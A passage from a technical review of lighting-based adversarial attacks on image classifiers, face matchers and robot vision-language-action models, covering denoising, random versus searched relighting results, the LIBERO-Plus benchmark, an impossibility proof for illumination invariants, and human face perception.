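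Liu and colleagues state that defences built on pixel budgets don't carry over to realistic changes, but their experiment with real oranges didn't include a model trained on noise, so it couldn't show whether noise training can improve recognition under a real projector.

### Denoising and distance

*Light as Deception* argues for studying lighting changes instead of noise partly because noise attacks are vulnerable to denoising. But the paper's main experiments don't run a denoiser on relit images, so they don't show that lighting attacks survive denoising.

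Simple arithmetic suggests that lighting attacks would survive denoising better than additive noise. Suppose a denoiser replaces each pixel with the average of a 5 by 5 block. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels shrinks by a factor of five, to 1.6. Shading that rises steadily across the block doesn't change at all, because the average of a steady slope equals its central value. Denoisers that preserve edges would also preserve the edge of a shadow. Fine detail is more vulnerable, so a denoiser might partly undo LightD's second stage or the vignettes that use a separate gain for each pixel.

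Denoising is also less reliable against noise than this example implies. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient calculation and search for noise that survives it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences against small pixel changes that later work found to be weaker than first reported.

Distance from the camera weakens printed noise much as a filter does. Suppose a sign printed with a noise pattern of 8 grey levels shrinks in the camera's view from 224 pixels across to 32. Each new pixel averages a block of 49 old ones, so noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to about 1 grey level. The printed pattern is part of the surface's albedo, so halving the light on the sign would halve the pattern again. Broad shading, by contrast, keeps its strength as the sign shrinks. An attacker can design coarser patterns to survive these losses, but they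 are easier to see and behave more like stickers than like noise.

Lighting attacks also have physical limits, as the tests with real lamps and projectors showed. But additive noise is fully effective only when the attacker can alter the image file, for example before uploading it to a website. Light is the more practical way to attack a camera on a street or a door.

### Realistic attackers or a measurable test

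Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers would keep to the limits usually assumed in research on additive noise. In more than fifty defence papers, the attacker starts with a randomly chosen image and can make only small changes to its pixels. Gilmer's team looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing case. For instance, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

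They also showed how narrow the protection can be. The best noise defence for MNIST digits had withstood many attempts to break it under the rules it was designed for. When the team altered only the background around each digit, leaving the digit plainly readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the model after a median of six tries.

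An attacker can leave the image alone and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake, so any loss of everyday accuracy also weakens security. In Kang's experiment, training with the overall limit of 2,400 raised the error rate on unaltered images from 13.3% to 23.2%. Whether the protection is worth the extra errors depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a noise-trained model was the better choice only if attackers using that kind of noise were present at least 7.1% of the time.

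Some of these arguments also apply to lighting attacks. A person who can aim a projector at a stop sign could put a bag over it, and a hat and sunglasses are simpler than a bulb on a robotic arm. But an attacker can switch off a light and leave no trace. A better reason to study lighting and test models against it is that harmful light also occurs without an attacker, as in the crashes in sun glare.

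The main argument for noise is that it is easier to evaluate. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, helped introduce small pixel changes as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. If the changes are small enough, the correct label can't change, so nobody has to check the altered images. Relighting might change the correct label, so people have to check the relit photographs. Noise also needs no renderer or relighting model, which might introduce errors. In a note to the paper, Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can be useful basic science when it reveals how networks work, even if its security benefits come later.

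A clean comparison has been hard to carry out. Finding the worst noise within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a weak search makes a model look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues recommend watching for "hardness inversion", where a model appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. Lighting studies have the same problem. In one, ellipses of light fooled a sign classifier less often than circles did, even though a circle is a kind of ellipse.

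If a lighting model has only a few parameters, such as the three in the skylight model, a tester can try a fine grid of values instead of searching for an adversarial one. People would then need to check only the images that the vision model gets wrong, to confirm that the object is still recognisable.

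## What the failures show about learned visual features

Testing a model under a fine grid of lighting conditions can measure how often it fails, but different weaknesses could produce the same failure rate. The model may never have seen such light in training, it may depend on features that light easily changes, or it may fail only under isolated lighting conditions that take a search to find. These explanations predict different results when someone picks the light at random, repaints the object or retrains the model.

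### Missing data, fragile cues and rare failure points

The simplest explanation for these failures is missing training data. People take most photographs in daylight or ordinary room light, so a training set contains few faces lit from below and few streets lit by a single torch. If this is the cause, a model should fail often under unusual light, even when nobody has searched for lighting that fools it. Adding pictures taken under such light should fix most of the failures, and other models trained on similar data should fail on the same images.

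A model could also be trained under varied lighting and still depend on fragile cues, because training rewards a correct label however the network reaches it. If colour, texture or the usual pattern of light and dark predicts the label well enough, the network can label the object without working out its shape and albedo. Any light that alters the cue would then cause errors, even if such light is common. Repainting the object under its original light would cause similar errors, which a lack of lighting data wouldn't explain. Extra lighting data would help only by pushing the network towards other cues, which is a drawback if the old cue was useful, as with the robot arms that stopped responding to colour.

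Vision models would have rare failure points even if they had no particular weakness to lighting. A flexible network assigns labels across a space of many thousands of dimensions, and small pockets of error can remain in regions where it is almost always right. Suppose one in 10,000 allowed lights causes an error on a given image. Trying 4,000 lights at random would then find an error on only about 33% of images. A search that follows the gradient, or that builds on its best attempts, can do much better. Retraining would move the pockets but wouldn't necessarily remove them.

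### Random and searched light side by side

The gap between random and searched light helps distinguish rare failure points from the other two explanations. The table lists the cases with a usable random-lighting control. Its last column gives the share of the total loss that random light alone caused.

| Case | No attack | Random | Searched | Share from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relit faces, FaceNet, budget 0.4 (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 4% |
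| Relit faces, FaceNet, budget 0.8 (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.725 | 17% |
| Relit faces, ArcFace, budget 0.8 (AUC) | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.730 | 32% |
| ITA, EVA-CLIP (accuracy) | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| ITA, OpenCLIP (accuracy) | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| ITA, OpenAI CLIP (accuracy) | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |
| White triangles, six ImageNet networks (images fooled) | – | 81.5% | 95.1% | 86% |
| Projected square, six affected toys (probability of correct label) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 98% |
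| Brightness ±40%, ordinary ImageNet network (accuracy) | 74.4% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 98% |

FaceNet at a budget of 0.4 is the clearest case of rare failure points, because random light hardly affects it. The pattern also holds on VGGFace2, the second face dataset Zhang and colleagues used, where random light accounts for 21% of the loss at the largest budget. A likely reason is that developers train face matchers to give the same embedding to different photographs of one person, and those photographs usually differ in lighting. That training would make a matcher tolerant of most lighting, but not all of it.

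The bottom two rows show the opposite pattern. The networks fail under almost any strong change, so the searches need not have found anything unusual. But the brightness row is weak evidence against rare failure points, because its search had only one setting to vary.

The CLIP models fall in between and probably have both kinds of weakness. However, the shares are not strictly comparable, because random triangles were tried repeatedly while each face was tested under only one random light.

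Retraining gives mixed evidence about why the models fail. The gains on real oranges are consistent with missing training data, while the sign classifiers' remaining failures after training on random shadows fit rare failure points better. Neither result distinguishes missing data from reliance on fragile cues. Distinguishing them requires both tests that change only the lighting and tests that change only the surfaces.

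### Robots under changed light

Controlled tests of this kind began with image classifiers. The benchmark 3D Common Corruptions (2022) used scene depth to make added effects follow the scene's geometry. PUG (2023) used a game engine to render the same objects while changing one factor at a time, such as lighting, background or pose.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to vision-language-action models. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as groceries. They varied one of seven factors at a time, including the light, background textures and object positions. They changed the light's strength, direction, colour or shadows without searching for harmful settings, so the results resemble a random-lighting control. According to *DIVA* (2026), 1,142 of the benchmark's 10,030 task variants change the light.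 A model attempts each lighting variant once, so a score near 86% has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

These are the percentages of tasks that seven of the ten models completed:

| Model | Original scenes | Changed light | Changed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
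| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task groups | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 |

Changing the light lowers performance by an average of 29.6 points across all ten models, almost exactly as much as changing the layout of the objects. Individual losses range from 6 to 72 points. Fei and colleagues describe the models as relatively resilient to light, which is true in comparison with changes of camera position but not with changes of layout.

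The version of OpenVLA-OFT that sees only a fixed view of the scene loses 27.1 points under changed light, while the version that also has a camera on the robot's wrist loses 11.3.

To find out why, Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's picture and left the wrist camera on. Three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks, but success fell to nearly zero when both pictures were black. The team concludes that the wrist camera supplies close-range cues that light hardly affects. The test shows that the wrist view contains enough information for many tasks, but not that this view stays stable under new lighting, because blacking out one camera is different from changing the light on the table. Relighting the picture from one camera at a time would answer that question.

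The version with only a fixed camera loses 2.8 points when the background textures change and 27.1 when the lighting changes. A new lamp changes the pixels of a soup can much more than new textures on the table do. The model may have learned to attend to the can but depend on its usual colour and brightness, which would be a fragile cue. Repainting the can under the same light would test this. Separate scores for coloured light, light from a new direction and new shadows would also help, because each affects a different cue.

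Several newer models do much better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that changed light lowers the score of π0.5, a successor to π0, by only 0.8 points and that of its own model by 1.6. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a model that describes movements relative to the camera's view completes 98.3% of the tasks under changed light. But the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) drops from completing 98.2% of the original tasks to 86.8% under changed light.

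Under the benchmark's official rules, models train only on demonstrations in the original scenes, so the lack of new lighting in those demonstrations can't by itself explain why one model loses 72 points and another less than one. Gaps in earlier training data may still matter, because many of these systems build on a VLM already trained on large image collections. *StarVLA-α* (2026) credits a strong VLM for its model's steady results. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead traces differences in robustness to how the VLM's output reaches the part that controls the arm. A system could thus contain features that tolerate new light and still fail because the controller doesn't use them.

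High scores under changed light may also overstate how well a robot sees. When Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, success rates dropped sharply, and they infer that the models had partly memorised the objects' usual positions. A robot that reaches for a remembered position relies less on the image, so changes in light affect it less, though the test with black frames showed that it still needs some visual input. A fairer test of vision would change the light and move the object in the same scene.

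### Why two images cannot rule out a single object

A program could avoid these failures altogether if it could compute a useful property of an image that lighting never changes. *In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves that no such property exists, even for matte objects under a single distant light. Any two images, even of different objects, could be pictures of one object under two lights, so a property that lighting never changed would have to be the same in every image and could not distinguish objects.

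Take two images I and J, both smooth and without completely black pixels, and any two lamps s and l. (The proof excludes only pairs of lamps whose sum points straight along the camera's line of sight.) The task is to find a surface, with normals n and albedo ρ, that looks like I under the first lamp and like J under the second:

I = ρ (s · n) and J = ρ (l · n).

Multiplying the first equation by l · n and the second by s · n makes their right-hand sides equal. The albedo then cancels, which leaves

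(I l − J s) · n = 0.

The normal depends only on the surface's slope, so this is a condition on the slope at each pixel. Chen and colleagues show that one can build a complete surface by following this condition along curves across the image. Either of the original equations then gives the albedo. They also show that suitable starting heights prevent the surface from casting shadows on itself, because such shadows would invalidate the formulas.

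The slope from left to right is −I/J if the first lamp shines horizontally from the right, the second shines from the camera, and the surface doesn't vary from top to bottom. The table shows this calculation for three pixels from two unrelated images, with both lamps at strength 1.

| Pixel | Image I | Image J | Slope | Albedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.57 |
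| Right | 0.6 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 0.67 |

At the right-hand pixel, the surface falls steeply and faces the first lamp almost directly. The cosine for that lamp is 0.89, and 0.67 × 0.89 gives the required 0.6. The cosine for the second lamp is 0.45, and 0.67 × 0.45 gives 0.3. The surface keeps falling towards the right, so nothing blocks either lamp.

Images I and J could show the same object under different lighting, so a property that doesn't depend on lighting must have the same value for both. The same argument applies to every pair of images, so the property has the same value for all of them and can't distinguish a horse from a teapot. This is true even if the positions of the lamps are known, because the proof works for lamps chosen in advance. The result also holds when light bounces between parts of the surface, provided that the property changes smoothly with the image.

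### How knowledge of likely scenes helps

The theorem places no limits on shape or paint. For an object to look like a horse under one lamp and a teapot under another, its slopes and paint would have to match at every point, which almost never happens in real objects. A program that accounts for which surfaces are common can therefore assign such an object a very low probability, even though it can't rule it out.

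Chen and colleagues looked for a feature that light rarely changes and chose the direction in which brightness increases fastest. On a flat painted surface, a distant lamp can strengthen or weaken the increase but can't change its direction, which is determined by the paint. On a plain mug, brightness varies around the curve but not from top to bottom, so the direction always lies across the mug. The team tested this on 1,280 photographs of 20 objects, each lit in turn by 64 flashes on a dome. The directions in two photographs of the same spot tended to agree.

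They then tested it on faces, using one frontally lit photograph of each of ten people as a reference. When the lamp was 50 to 77 degrees to the side, comparing directions misidentified 1.4% of images, while comparing brightness by simple correlation misidentified 65%. Ten people is a very small sample, but the difference is large, and the method needed no training on faces under varied light.

Even this feature has a worst case, in which a moving lamp reverses the edge on the folded card and the direction turns by 180 degrees. A recogniser that works from single photographs has to rely on some regularity like this, and an attacker can look for lighting that breaks it. Some failures are therefore unavoidable in principle, although the theorem does not show how common they are among ordinary scenes.

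The proof also doesn't show that the failures in the experiments were unavoidable. It assumes the object can be chosen freely, whereas a lighting attacker has to work with the mug or road sign that is already there. The images of that mug under all smooth lights fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They may lie well apart from the images of any kettle, in which case a model that represented mugs and kettles well could distinguish them under any of those lights.

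A probe, which is a simple formula fitted to a fixed network's internal values to predict a property of the scene, could help show how much of this knowledge the network has. To test for albedo, one could render objects in several shades under several lights, fit the probe under some of the lights and test it under the others. If its estimates stayed correct under the new lights, the network would have separated albedo from lighting to some extent. If they changed with the lighting, the network would mostly be recording brightness. The probe couldn't be perfectly accurate because, as Chen and colleagues note, even knowing an object's exact shape doesn't determine its albedo under arbitrary soft light. A successful probe also wouldn't prove that the network uses the albedo information when it assigns a label.

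### How people cope with the same changes

Faces are hard to recognize because they have similar shapes, while lighting can greatly change the image of any one face. Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994), in *Face Recognition*, measured both effects. *Illumination Cones for Recognition Under Variable Lighting* credits them with observing that a change of light often alters a face image more than a change of person does. A program that matched faces by pixel similarity alone would therefore often match two different people photographed under the same light.

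Moses and colleagues also tried representations meant to reduce the effect of light, such as edge maps and filters that respond to stripes of a given width and direction. None could overcome a change in the light's direction on its own, although those that emphasised horizontal features coped better. FaceNet's small losses under random relighting are impressive by comparison. It must have learned to discount much of the effect of lighting, although a search can still find lighting that makes it fail.

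People also discount the effects of lighting, but imperfectly. Johnston, Hill and Carman found in 1992 that people recognise faces less well when they are lit from below. They suggested that this lighting disrupts how people perceive a face's shape, which would make sense if people assume that light comes from above, as it does from the sun and most lamps. FaceNet also seemed sensitive to lighting changes at the bottom of the face, but the similarity is only suggestive because nobody tested people and FaceNet on the same images.

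People also use the patterns of light and dark that shading attacks disturb. In a 1992 study by Bruce and colleagues, people identified faces almost as well from computer-drawn sketches that kept the light and dark areas as from the original photographs. Relying on shading is therefore not a fault in itself, and a useful comparison would measure how much accuracy people and models each lose under the same lighting.

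### Brittle model or ambiguous image

An error shows that a model is brittle if the image still contains enough information to give the right answer. If 18 out of 20 people who see only the altered image name the object correctly, the model has failed to use information that is there. If their answers vary widely, or if most of them make the same mistake as the model, the image is ambiguous and the failure is only weak evidence about the model's features.

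A comparison between people and a model has to show people the same image that the model receives. A sign classifier may work from a blurred crop only 32 pixels wide, which may leave people uncertain too. If people see the full street photograph instead, they can use the shape of the post, the road and the direction of other shadows, and the model will look more brittle than it is.

When an image is ambiguous, a good model should spread its confidence over the plausible labels. The network came close to this when it split its confidence between "miniskirt" and "T-shirt". Its confident "sleeping bag" for a pair of boots is a worse failure, even if some people would be unsure about the picture. A system can request another photograph when confidence is low, but a confident error would not trigger that request.

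Another photograph can resolve an ambiguity that training cannot. The impossibility proof applies to single images, and Chen and colleagues point out that properties unaffected by light can exist when a program has several images of the same object. Moving the lamp and taking a second picture would distinguish the folded card from the flat sheet, because the darker half can become the brighter one only on the card. Designers can often have a robot resolve such an ambiguity before it acts, by moving its camera or switching on a light.
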